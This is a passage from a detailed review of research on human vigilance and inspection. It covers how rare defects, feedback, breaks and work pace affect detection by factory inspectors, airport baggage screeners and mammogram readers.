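Buser and colleagues could not rely on ordinary d′ because it came out higher when threats were rarer, even though the screeners also worked faster. They thought it implausible that rarity had made the screeners both quicker and better, so they used a related measure, dₐ, which allows for more variation among bags with threats than among harmless ones. By this measure, sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then stayed level.

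The screeners' criterion did change. Between the first and second 20 minutes, they raised fewer false alarms when threats were rare and more when threats were common, and then their false-alarm rate settled. They knew the prevalence beforehand but seem to have needed experience of it to adapt fully. This is consistent with a mistaken expectation causing part of the early change. It also explains why a break after 20 minutes had so little to restore.

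The experiment could have missed a small decline. The researchers acknowledge that they had too little data to confirm a drop of two percentage points in the hit rate. The screeners also saw far more threats than they would at work and learned after each one whether they had found it, which may have kept them alert.

Two other experiments suggest the same thing. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave students an hour of simulated screening and found no difference between five-minute breaks, ten-minute breaks and breaks taken whenever the students liked. Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners for four hours and found that hits, false alarms and decision times all fell between the first hour and the last, but A′ did not. A change of criterion tends to lower A′, so its stability is good evidence that these screeners had not become worse at recognising threats.

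### Where the 20-minute limit comes from

The European 20-minute limit doesn't seem to come from studies of baggage screening. Buser (2023) writes in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that it probably rests on laboratory vigilance research, citing a conversation with an airport security expert. Teichner concluded from such research that at least half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. If so, a 20-minute limit comes too late to prevent most of it.

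Mackworth's results give some support to a 30-minute limit, since his observers recovered fully after a break between two half-hour watches. But his observers watched a clock face and had nothing to search. The results also cannot show that 30 minutes is better than 20 or 45.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. They asked 22 screeners to work for up to an hour at a time, or less if they felt tired, while another 19 kept to the 20-minute rule. They measured detection with fictitious threats that software inserted into the X-ray images of real bags. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes and the second group's 21. The two groups' hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%.

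Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. They also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, which suggests that they were searching less or demanding more evidence. Buser and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not know how many of the bags sent for a manual search were harmless.

Because screeners could choose when to stop, the result may look better than it would have with a fixed hour. A screener who felt she was losing concentration could leave after 25 minutes, so the figures for the later minutes come disproportionately from people who still felt able to work. Most of those surveyed said screening became difficult after 30 to 40 minutes, and Buser and colleagues suggest sessions of that length if other airports get similar results. They also found that differences between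 screeners affected the hit rate far more than time or workload did, which is a reason to let people choose when to stop, within an upper limit.

These numbers may not apply to a factory, where the pace of work can differ. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, detection held steady at a slow pace, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The spectacle-lens inspectors had about five seconds per lens, or 12 a minute. A lens is simpler than a suitcase, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the airport results give the least reason to expect steady detection when work is fast.

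There is even less evidence on rotation. In the four-month airport study, screeners either took a break or moved to another post after each session, so the study could not show whether changing tasks is as good as resting. A manager can still justify breaks because screeners reported distress without them, even if breaks do not help anyone find more defects.

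## Whether the order of defects and feedback matter

Two shifts can have the same prevalence of defects but differ in when the defects occur. On one, a worn mould cracks every hundredth jar. On the other, all the jars are good for hours, and then an oven fault cracks a whole run of them within minutes. If inspectors adapt to how often they meet defects, the order may affect how many they miss. Feedback on which of their verdicts were wrong may also matter.

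### How a running estimate could form

An inspector seldom knows the prevalence of the jars in front of her, so she has to infer it from the jars she has already seen. One simple way is to keep a running estimate and adjust it slightly after each jar:

new estimate = old estimate + (jar − old estimate)/50

Here "jar" is 1 if the jar was cracked and 0 if it was good. Dividing by 50 makes the last few dozen jars count most. If her estimate is 1%, a cracked jar raises it to 3%. Each good jar then lowers it by a fiftieth of its value, so it falls to 1.1% after 50 good jars and to 0.4% after 100.

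Now suppose she has a d′ of 3, learns the truth about each jar as it leaves, and always uses the threshold that would make the fewest errors if her current estimate were right. In each of these streams, 1% of the jars are cracked:

| Order of the cracked jars | Her estimate just before a cracked jar | Share of cracked jars missed |
|---|---|---|
| One in every hundred, evenly spaced | 0.3% | 66% |
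| At random | 1% on average | about 60% |
| Five in a row, then 495 good jars | almost 0 before the first, 8% before the fifth | 46% |

The inspector does worst when cracked jars are evenly spaced, because each one arrives after 99 good jars, when her estimate of the defect rate is lowest. When five cracked jars come in a row, she misses the first more than 99% of the time but the fifth only 25% of the time.

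A real inspector might learn the rhythm if defects came at perfectly regular intervals, since people detect more signals when the timing is regular. She would also remember earlier shifts, so her estimate would probably not fall close to zero. The most doubtful assumption is that she learns whether each jar was really cracked. If she has only her own verdicts, she will probably pass the first cracked jar, count it as good and be no better prepared for the second, so she may miss the whole run.

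### How far back people look

The divisor of 50 comes from Wolfe and Van Wert, who gradually lowered the prevalence of targets from 100% to zero and raised it again over 1,000 displays. People's misses and search times lagged behind these changes. The researchers estimated from the length of the lag that people were drawing on about the last four dozen displays.

Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, looked at shorter runs. Fifteen people searched simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with 300 bags at each prevalence of 6%, 50% and 94%. They learned after each bag whether they had been right. Nobody told them the prevalence, but their average guesses afterwards were close, at 7%, 55% and 92%.

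The researchers then checked whether people searched a bag for longer if more of the previous ten bags had contained a weapon. In the 50% block, each extra percentage point of weapons among those ten bags added only about 2.8 milliseconds to the time people took to declare a bag clear, an increase that could have been due to chance. In a letter search with more people and more displays, the increase was also 2.8 milliseconds, but it was statistically reliable.

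An effect this weak is consistent with a running estimate that updates slowly. With a divisor of 50, the last ten bags make up about 18% of the estimate. Raising the prevalence of a whole block added about 7 milliseconds per percentage point between 6% and 50%, and about 28 between 50% and 94%. The effect of the last ten bags was therefore between a tenth and two-fifths of the whole-block effect.

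It is harder to say what happens at 1%. Four dozen jars would contain no cracked ones about 62% of the time, so an inspector who remembered only those could hardly tell a prevalence of 1% from one of 0.1%. But her expectations may adjust after a certain number of defects rather than a certain number of jars. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) describes an experiment in which prevalence changed halfway through 600 displays. People's response times adjusted within ten targets, whether the targets came close together or far apart. If inspectors learn in the same way, spacing matters less than the table suggests. But at a prevalence of 1%, it takes about 1,000 jars for ten defects to appear, and an inspector without feedback will not notice all ten.

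### Defects on a schedule

The order of defects may also affect how much inspectors look, regardless of what they expect to find. Badalamente and Ayoub (1969), in *A Behavioral Analysis of an Assembly Line Inspection Task*, treated looking as a behaviour rewarded by finding a defect. They placed defective products on an assembly line according to four schedules from reinforcement research. In a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many times a person has responded, and in an interval schedule it depends on how much time has passed. Either type can be fixed or vary around an average.

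Badalamente and Ayoub showed that finding defects can reinforce looking, and attributed the vigilance decrement on the line to how the schedules rewarded looking. A manager could therefore see fading attention as the result of a job that rarely rewards it, rather than as a failing in the inspector.

The difference between ratio and interval schedules matters most when the inspector sets her own pace. If every hundredth jar is cracked (a ratio schedule), she finds the next one sooner by working faster, but if a cracked jar turns up every ten minutes regardless of her pace (an interval schedule), working faster doesn't help. On a belt that moves at a constant speed, the two schedules are equivalent.

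Hollands found that people look more just after they find a target. An inspector who does this looks harder at the jar that follows a cracked one. This helps her when defects come in clusters, but not when the next cracked jar comes 100 jars later.

It also helps only after she has found a defect, and the first defects in a run come when she is least ready for them. When she finds one, she should therefore recheck the jars she has just passed. A short stretch of belt before the packing machine would let her do this and also correct hasty verdicts.

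### Telling people what to expect

Factory supervisors often have information about defect prevalence that inspectors lack. If a machine has just broken down, for instance, a supervisor could warn inspectors that the next batch will have more defects, but such warnings help less than one might hope.

In a second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues showed one of two symbols before each bag. One symbol meant that the bag had a 50% chance of containing a weapon. In one block, the other symbol meant a 6% chance, which brought the overall prevalence to 20%. In another block, it meant a 94% chance, which brought the prevalence to 80%. The symbols were always accurate, and people learned roughly what they meant.

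People gave up a little sooner after the 6% symbol and searched a little longer after the 94% symbol. But they were still partly relying on the bags they had already seen. After the 50% symbol, they searched longer in the 80% block than in a block where every bag had a 50% chance of containing a weapon, even though the chance for the next bag was the same in both. The symbols had no reliable effect on misses.

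Lau and Huang had found much the same in 2010 with coloured backgrounds that signalled a prevalence of 10% or 50%. The colours changed how long people searched, but how often they missed targets depended on the overall prevalence. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* suggests that people estimate prevalence from direct experience, and that indirect information such as a cue cannot override that estimate.

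Other experiments do find an effect on misses. *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches* (Ishibashi and Kita, 2014) reports that cues about the chance of a target changed both the miss rate and the decision criterion. In *Great expectations* (2021), Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff changed a single sentence of the instructions. Some people read, correctly, that a display could hold one or two targets, while others read that it could hold none, one or two. Those who thought a display might have no target searched for less time, found fewer targets and made fewer false alarms. They received no feedback that could have corrected this belief.

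This conflict is hard to resolve because the tasks differ in many ways. Instructions may matter most when people have little else to go on. In *Great expectations* the sentence came before the search began, whereas participants in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment had hundreds of bags to go on as well as the symbols.

Tai and colleagues tested what happens when new information contradicts training. Forty-eight students played firefighters in virtual burning buildings and had to remove explosive cylinders before rescuing a trapped person. Each building held 25 cylinders, which differed only in width. Half the students trained in buildings with an average of two explosive cylinders, and half in buildings with an average of six. Half of each group then switched to buildings with the other average. The researchers truthfully told all the students whether to expect far fewer, many more or about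 as many explosive cylinders as before.

Among students who faced two explosive cylinders in the test, those who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, despite the warning. The number in training made no difference to students who faced six in the test. An alarm and the threat of an explosion did not change the pattern. Misses were rare in every group, probably because leaving an explosive cylinder behind could make the rescue fail, while removing a harmless one took only a few seconds.

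With 12 students per group, the experiment could have overlooked smaller effects. Still, it suggests that an inspector who has trained on trays with many defective jars will reject too many good jars for a while on the real line, even if her supervisor explains that defects there are rare. Those extra rejections may be acceptable if misses are expensive.

Inspecting one product can also affect how people inspect another. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people switch between two searches. Targets appeared in half the displays of one search and in 10%, 50% or 90% of the displays of the other. The prevalence in one search affected performance in the other only when the items looked the same. An inspector who alternates between two similar jars might therefore treat both as if they had the same defect rate.

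### When rare things seem more common

In the studies described so far, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the reverse. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Participants who kept seeing as many blue dots as before did not change how they judged the colours.

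People in a study by Levari and colleagues widened what they counted as blue as blue dots became rarer. The researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. It persisted when they told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue. People also widened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when these became rarer.

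An inspector of spectacle lenses might likewise start to reject lenses with faint scratches that she used to pass if better polishing made bad scratches rare. Her false alarms would then rise as defects became rarer, whereas the low-prevalence effect predicts that they would fall.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. Levari and colleagues' earlier experiments gave none, while many of those that found the low-prevalence effect did. In the new experiment, 60 people judged 600 dots with feedback after each one and 600 without. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 in each set. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed largely the same.

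The researchers repeated the test with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy. With feedback, people again became stricter about calling a shape rounded. Without feedback, they became looser, but only if they did that part first. Those who started with feedback apparently kept the strict standard they had just learned.

Lyu and colleagues attribute both effects to what people can monitor. Without feedback, an inspector knows only her own answers. She notices that she now seldom rejects anything, suspects that she has become too lenient and starts to reject more. With feedback, she can see her errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 jars at a prevalence of 1%, the inspector with the midway threshold makes 661 false alarms and 7 misses. She would hear of 94 false alarms for every miss, so she would become more reluctant to reject.

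An inspector without feedback could also take her few rejections as a sign that few jars are defective, and reject even fewer. If she instead thought that her own standard had changed, she would reject more.

Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, propose that people could learn how common something is without feedback by asking what they would have concluded about each item if both answers had been equally likely. An inspector who did this could learn the prevalence of defects from the evidence itself, avoiding the circularity of learning it from verdicts that her expectations had already influenced.

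### Does feedback decide the matter in search?

Judging the colour of one dot differs from searching a jar for a crack. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the feedback explanation with a task in which people searched for a T among L shapes. Low prevalence increased misses only when people received feedback. Without feedback, people made more false alarms when targets were rare.

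Studies of medical images found similar results. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study by Wolfe, people judged photographs of skin lesions. With feedback, low prevalence made them more cautious, and that caution carried over into the next set of pictures. Without feedback, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, though the reversal was not statistically reliable. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), people tried to identify cancerous blood cells. Feedback again made them more cautious when targets were rare, but without it their criterion did not shift significantly.

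But even without feedback, people can miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when they are common. This happened in Dewis and colleagues' search for Ts and in Fleck and Mitroff's search for hammers and other tools, although Fleck and Mitroff had told participants when tools would be rare. Perhaps people widen a category only when some items are ambiguous, such as a dot that could reasonably be called purple or blue. A hammer is clearly a tool, and someone who stops searching before she reaches it will miss it however broadly she defines a tool.

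Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared search at a prevalence of 1% to 30% with search at about 50%. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread among individuals. Researchers usually call a g of 0.8 a large effect.

| | Average effect of low prevalence (g) | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
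|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (more cautious) | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 | 0.10 to 3.50 |
| Sensitivity (lower) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The size of this shift in criterion varied greatly between studies, though a new study should nearly always find a shift in the same direction. The shift grew by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence.

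The shift was 0.97 larger in studies that gave feedback after every display than in studies that gave none. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be very small or very large. Feedback at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but all six of those results came from one publication.

The feedback result calls for caution because Caruso and colleagues compared different studies rather than assigning people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. They also ran 24 such analyses, of which about one would reach the usual standard of significance by chance alone. Two reached that standard, and they had predicted both.

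The pooled estimate of the criterion shift may also be too high. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely cause, and they doubt that missing studies could overturn such a large effect. They had enough data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, where many factories operate.

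The evidence suggests that feedback influences the effect of rarity but does not fully determine it. When people sort single, ambiguous items, feedback can reverse the effect. In search, feedback usually makes people more cautious about reporting rare targets, but they can become cautious without it.

### Telling people they miss too much

If honest feedback makes people more cautious about reporting a target because most of their errors are false alarms, feedback that stresses misses should make them less cautious. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed a target in some displays that had none. Those people found more real targets and raised more false alarms. They also gained and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

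Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After every 100 images, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third received no feedback. None of the figures were based on participants' actual performance.

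People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the other two groups, but they raised more false alarms and searched longer before answering that there was no cancer. Their d′ did not differ from the other groups', so they had traded misses for false alarms. Flattering feedback had no measurable effect except on how people felt. Those who received it rated their own effort and motivation highest, while those told they were doing badly rated theirs lowest, despite searching longer.

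The researchers told another group that both their misses and their false alarms were worse than average, hoping to reduce misses without increasing false alarms. False alarms rose anyway, and misses did not reliably fall.

Appeals to motivation had less of a downside. People who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer Ts among Ls, with no reliable rise in false alarms, but the pledge did not help people who searched mammograms. A passage about the importance of finding cancers did reduce misses in mammograms, again without a measurable rise in false alarms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that a pledge might help most in work that seems to lack a purpose, such as checking a conveyor belt for rotten fruit.

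Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw only 20 targets, in a single session. Inspectors do the job for months, and a pledge may mean little to them two months after they sign it. Giving them false feedback is bad management because it means lying to them about their work. It would also lose its effect once they discovered the deception, which could happen as soon as they compared their figures with customer complaints. As Lyu and colleagues point out, people stop heeding information that they know to be unreliable.

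### The errors an inspector hears about

In a factory, nobody can tell an inspector after every jar whether she was right. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) notes that security checks would not need a screener if someone already knew the correct answers. Any feedback the inspector does get is likely to be mostly about good jars she rejected, since whoever reworks or scraps the rejects will notice if many are good. The defective jars she misses leave with the good ones, and a complaint about one may arrive weeks later, if at all.

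An inspector who gets such feedback learns that she rejects too much. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, she will become more reluctant to reject and will miss more defects without being told. She could end up missing more defects than an inspector who gets no feedback.

Rechecking a sample of the passed jars corrects the imbalance slowly. In the example of 10,000 jars, the inspector with the midway threshold passes 9,246, of which 7 are cracked. If the factory rechecks 500 of those, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding a missed crack, whereas checking the 754 rejected jars would reveal all 661 false alarms. Inserting items with known defects would reveal misses much sooner, because the factory would know in advance that those items should be rejected.

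Full and prompt feedback would not necessarily reduce misses either. At the British glassworks, inspectors' thresholds began to follow the fault rate once they learned their results sooner, and inspectors whose thresholds do this miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If misses are very expensive, a factory should therefore tell inspectors what share of the defects they missed and what those misses cost, rather than their total number of errors.

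When defects are a matter of degree, such as a faint scratch or slightly dark glass, a factory without feedback should also watch for the opposite drift, in which inspectors start to reject items they used to pass. This may be happening if rejections hold steady after the process has improved. Asking inspectors to be consistent is unlikely to be enough, since it did not work in Levari and colleagues' experiments even when participants were paid. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the shift was much the same whether or not people had seen examples of the categories. A better check is to have inspectors judge the same borderline items every few months and compare the verdicts.

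## Whether the findings hold for trained inspectors at work

Most people in the experiments on fading attention and rare targets were students or volunteers who did the task once, for an hour or two. Inspectors do it for years, and a defect they miss may harm a customer. Sceptics have long doubted that the findings apply to them. Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the doubts about that finding are weak. The doubts about fading attention are stronger, because several groups of professionals have worked for an hour or more with little or no decline.

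### The case against the laboratory

In a 1969 *Human Factors* review of vigilance research, Smith and Lucaccini found little or no evidence that the decline seen in laboratories occurs in industry. They argued that inspectors have stronger motives, more practice and more varied work than volunteers, and often set their own pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out another difference, which is that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, while an expert who screens medical images can look at each one for as long as she chooses.

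Some evidence supports the argument about motives. Gurley (1971), in *Effects of a Varying Environment on the Performance of an Inspection Task*, describes a 1953 experiment by D. C. Fraser in which people searched a roll of film for 20 holes about 3 millimetres wide among many 2-millimetre ones. They missed 39 of the larger holes in total when the experimenter was out of the room and 16 when the experimenter was there. An inspector who works among colleagues may benefit in the same way. But motivation may not prevent a decline for long. Gurley reports that after Mackworth's telephone call, detection rose above its starting level and then fell again.

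Gurley tried to supply variety by changing the colour of the lighting. Sixteen people checked small printed circuits on a simulated assembly line for an hour without a break, one every five seconds. About 7% of the circuits were defective. Half the people worked under white light and half under light that changed colour at irregular intervals. The people under white light did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the sceptics, because coloured light is a poor substitute for varied work.

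Embrey complained in 1976 that too much research on people at work came from narrow laboratory studies that industry could not readily use. He also stressed how varied inspection is. Some inspectors listened to vacuum cleaners for mechanical faults, and others rolled needles under their palms to check that they were straight, so no single task could represent all inspection work. In 1987 Robert Mackie asked whether researchers were ready to recommend remedies for lost vigilance when their tasks had so little in common with operators' real work.

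*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that only four of the 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline had looked for it in people doing their real jobs.

One of the four, a Royal Air Force report from 1944, counts against the sceptics' view. It found that detection fell after 30 minutes among radar operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. But the report was brief and gave few details about the method, and it left out the number of operators. In a later study, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

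*The dangers of occupational vigilance*, a recent review of research across many jobs, reports consistent declines in vigilance within 5 to 15 minutes. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory simulations rather than ordinary work, and it concentrates on safety-critical jobs, so the review is not a strong reply to the sceptics.

### Rare targets and trained eyes

Researchers can test whether rarity affects professionals by giving them the same cases twice, once when targets are rare and once when they are common. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe did this in 2013 with mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per thousand women. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare.

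The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, and they missed 12%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in laboratories can miss 40% or more of rare targets.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence. No patient was waiting for a result during the special session, so a radiologist could report a doubtful shadow without sending a healthy woman for more tests. Some of the improvement from 30% to 12% may therefore have come from false alarms having less serious consequences. The comparison is still unusually good evidence, because the cancers were the same and the first reading was real work.

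Evans and colleagues found in 2011 that cytologists, who examine cervical smears, missed a larger share of abnormal cells when these were rare. The average miss rate understates the problem if the rarest targets are also the most serious. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* notes that this is generally true of lesions.

Airport security officers show the effect too. In 2013 Wolfe and others tested 125 newly trained US officers as part of their final assessment. The officers missed a larger share of the threats in simulated bags when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. They received feedback only when threats were common, which may have contributed to the difference. Because the officers were new to the job, the experiment could not show whether the effect persists after years at a checkpoint.

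Miss rates have been far higher in undercover tests. In one, US airport screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, and in another they missed 95%. These tests can't establish that rarity was the cause, because nobody repeated them at a time when weapons were common. The testers may also have hidden the mock weapons unusually well.

Caruso and colleagues pooled experiments on rare targets and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far prevalence moved the criterion. They warn that laboratory experiments may overstate the effect for ordinary work, because feedback after every display makes it larger and most workplaces give none. In the blast-cell experiments, feedback increased the effect for experts as well as novices. The mammogram result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the radiologists got no immediate feedback and still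 missed far more cancers when cancer was rare.

The best factory evidence is from the British glassworks, where inspectors' thresholds followed the fault rate once they learned their results sooner. According to Gurley, the 80 inspectors in Harris's experiment detected almost as large a share of defects when the defect rate was 1% as when it was 16%, but a much smaller share at 0.25%. See's test of precision parts can't show whether the defect rate matters, because all the inspectors checked the same parts and so the rate never varied.

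Embrey studied real inspection at a university physics department and at the film manufacturer Ilford, but he had to return to the laboratory to vary how common defects were, because a factory cannot change its defect rate for a study. In the laboratory, people adjusted their criterion suitably when the defect rate changed between sessions if they got feedback, and when it changed within a session if he had warned them. These results may not apply to inspectors whose supervisors give them neither feedback nor warnings.

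### Why a decline is hard to measure at work

To learn whether an inspector misses more defects late in her shift, a researcher has to know which items were defective. On most production lines nobody knows this beforehand, because the inspection is how defects are found. The researcher would have to recheck everything she passed, using a better method than hers.

There are also very few defects to count. If an inspector checks 720 items an hour, the lens factory's target of five seconds each, and 1% are defective, she sees three or four defects every half-hour. Suppose her hit rate falls from 85% in the first half-hour to 80% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a researcher would need about 900 defects from each half-hour. Collecting them would take 250 one-hour sessions and 180,000 items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would take 2,500 sessions and 1.8 million items.

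Counting rejected items is much easier, but the count is ambiguous. An inspector who rejects fewer jars in the second hour may be missing more cracks, raising fewer false alarms or receiving better jars.

The items may also change during a shift. If a mould wears down, the cracks it causes may grow larger and easier to see, which would hide a decline in the inspector's performance. Radiologists sometimes put difficult cases aside for later, which could make their performance seem to decline when it hasn't.

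*Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) gives practical guidance to researchers who want to study vigilance in the field. It appeared in *Human Factors*, the journal that published the sceptical review of 1969. The largest data sets so far come from breast screening and airport security. In breast screening, many of the cancers that readers miss are found within a few years. At airports, fictitious threats are added to X-ray images, which gives researchers cases with known answers.

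### A million mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of work at 46 English breast-screening centres, covering more than a million women and 360 trained readers. Each reader had to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year to stay qualified. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed after developing symptoms in the next three years. The prevalence was therefore about 1%, and screening missed about 19% of the cancers, though some of those may have been invisible at the time.

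For each reading, the researchers counted how many women's mammograms the reader had examined since last pausing for at least 20 minutes. Readers chose their own pace and breaks. They spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms, so most of them took more than two hours to examine those of 200 women.

As a session went on, readers worked faster and recalled fewer women for further tests:

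| | Start of session | 100th woman | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women recalled | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The share of cancers that readers found did not change significantly, so most of the recalls they avoided were false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates equals 28,400 needless recalls. The readers' d′ stayed about the same while their criterion rose.

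The study controlled unusually well for changes in the items over a session. In half of the original trial, two readers examined each batch in opposite orders, so the women one reader saw first were the ones the other saw last. Both readers sped up and called back fewer women as they went along. The trend also appeared among sessions of equal length, so it can't be explained by faster readers who call back fewer women choosing to work longer.

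Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that the laboratory literature wrongly predicts what happens in this job. That goes a little too far, because a change can be real without being statistically significant. Their best estimate was that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five additional women, which compounds to a fall of about 8% in the detection rate over 200 women. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%.

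Greater caution alone would produce a fall of this size. Take a reader who finds 80% of cancers at the start of a session and then raises her threshold until her recalls drop from 4.66% to 3.24%. By the formulas for d′ and c, she would end up finding about 74%. (This is a rough calculation, since it assumes that healthy women's mammograms vary as much as those of women with cancer.)

An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists did report a small decline. By the hundredth case, radiologists were finding about 5% fewer cancers than in the first ten cases and raising 19% fewer false alarms. The English estimate amounts to a fall of about 4% over a hundred cases, so the two estimates are close even though the studies reached different conclusions. The Norwegian researchers left out cancers that screening had missed and could not tell whether radiologists had postponed difficult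 cases, so their figure is also uncertain.

Breaks seem to have made readers more willing to report a cancer, with more false alarms as a result. Readers who returned after at least eight hours away began by recalling about 5% of women, and those who took shorter breaks began slightly lower. In both cases the rate then fell again. Where an inspector's misses are very expensive, this could be a reason to keep regular breaks, even though Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers work through several batches if they wish.

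An hour or two of steady reading is also very different from a ten-hour shift. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours in a row. Researchers compared the trainees' first reports on 8,062 images with the final ones. Major discrepancies, the kind that could affect a patient, occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major discrepancies in longer and busier shifts, especially towards the end. People may therefore perform well for two hours but still tire over a day, and a short break may help them less in the evening than in the morning.

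### Busy hours at the airport

In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 images with fictitious threats that 1,482 screeners at a European airport had inspected over two years. The hit rate fell during sessions, which lasted up to 25 minutes, and fell more steeply on days when screeners handled more bags per minute.

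The decline was tiny, but with so many images it was still statistically reliable. In the researchers' model, an average screener at the checkpoint found about 86.9% of the threats at the average point in a session and about 86.6% one standard deviation later. The differences between screeners were far larger. A screener one standard deviation better than average found about 92% of the threats, and one who was one standard deviation worse found about 80%.

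Meuter and Lacherez found a much bigger drop at a fast pace, of seven percentage points within half an hour. Part of the gap may be because Latscha and colleagues had only each screener's average workload for the whole day, so a very busy quarter of an hour on a quiet day could go unnoticed. Heavy workloads may also be uncommon. In the four-month field study by Buser and colleagues, only about 15% of images came at the busy times when the hit rate fell.

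Screeners in the two-year study worked both at the noisy checkpoint and in a quiet room away from the passengers. In the quiet room, they found about one percentage point more of the threats, or about 9% fewer misses. But the hit rate declined equally in both places, so noise and impatient passengers probably did not cause the decline.

Both airport teams favour Rubinstein's 2020 dynamic-allocation resource theory, which holds that people conserve their mental resources, often without being aware of it, by searching each item for less time, rather than running out of them. At the airport studied for two years, screeners spent less and less time on the threats they missed as a session went on, while the time they took to find a threat hardly changed. If they were exhausted, they would be expected to slow down. The mammogram readers also sped up, and they too became more reluctant to report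 anything.

Like the four-month study, the two-year airport study by Latscha and colleagues had no false-alarm figures, so neither can show whether the screeners saw less or reported less.

For a factory, the pace of the work and who controls it probably matter more than the length of the session. Mammogram readers decide when to move on and when to rest, and their detection fell little if at all. Airport screeners have at most 20 seconds per image at one of the airports, and their performance declined mainly when they were busy. An inspector beside a fast belt controls neither the pace nor, usually, the breaks. In those respects she is closer to the laboratory volunteers than to a radiologist, so the sceptics' argument about self-pacing does not apply to her.

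A factory could copy the English trial to test whether its own inspectors detect fewer defects as they work. Two inspectors would check the same numbered trays for an hour, one starting from the first tray and the other from the last. If their detection declines, most defects that only one inspector catches should be ones that she saw early and her colleague saw late. The factory would have to recheck only the items that either inspector rejected, which is far less work than rechecking everything. It would not learn about defects that both inspectors missed, and it would need many such hours if defects were rare.

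## Whether inserting known defects helps inspectors find real ones

A factory can make defects less rare for its inspectors by adding known ones. A jar factory, for example, can occasionally put a cracked jar on the belt and record whether the inspector rejects it. The factory soon learns what share of the planted jars the inspector misses, but it is harder to find out whether planting them also helps the inspector catch more real defects.

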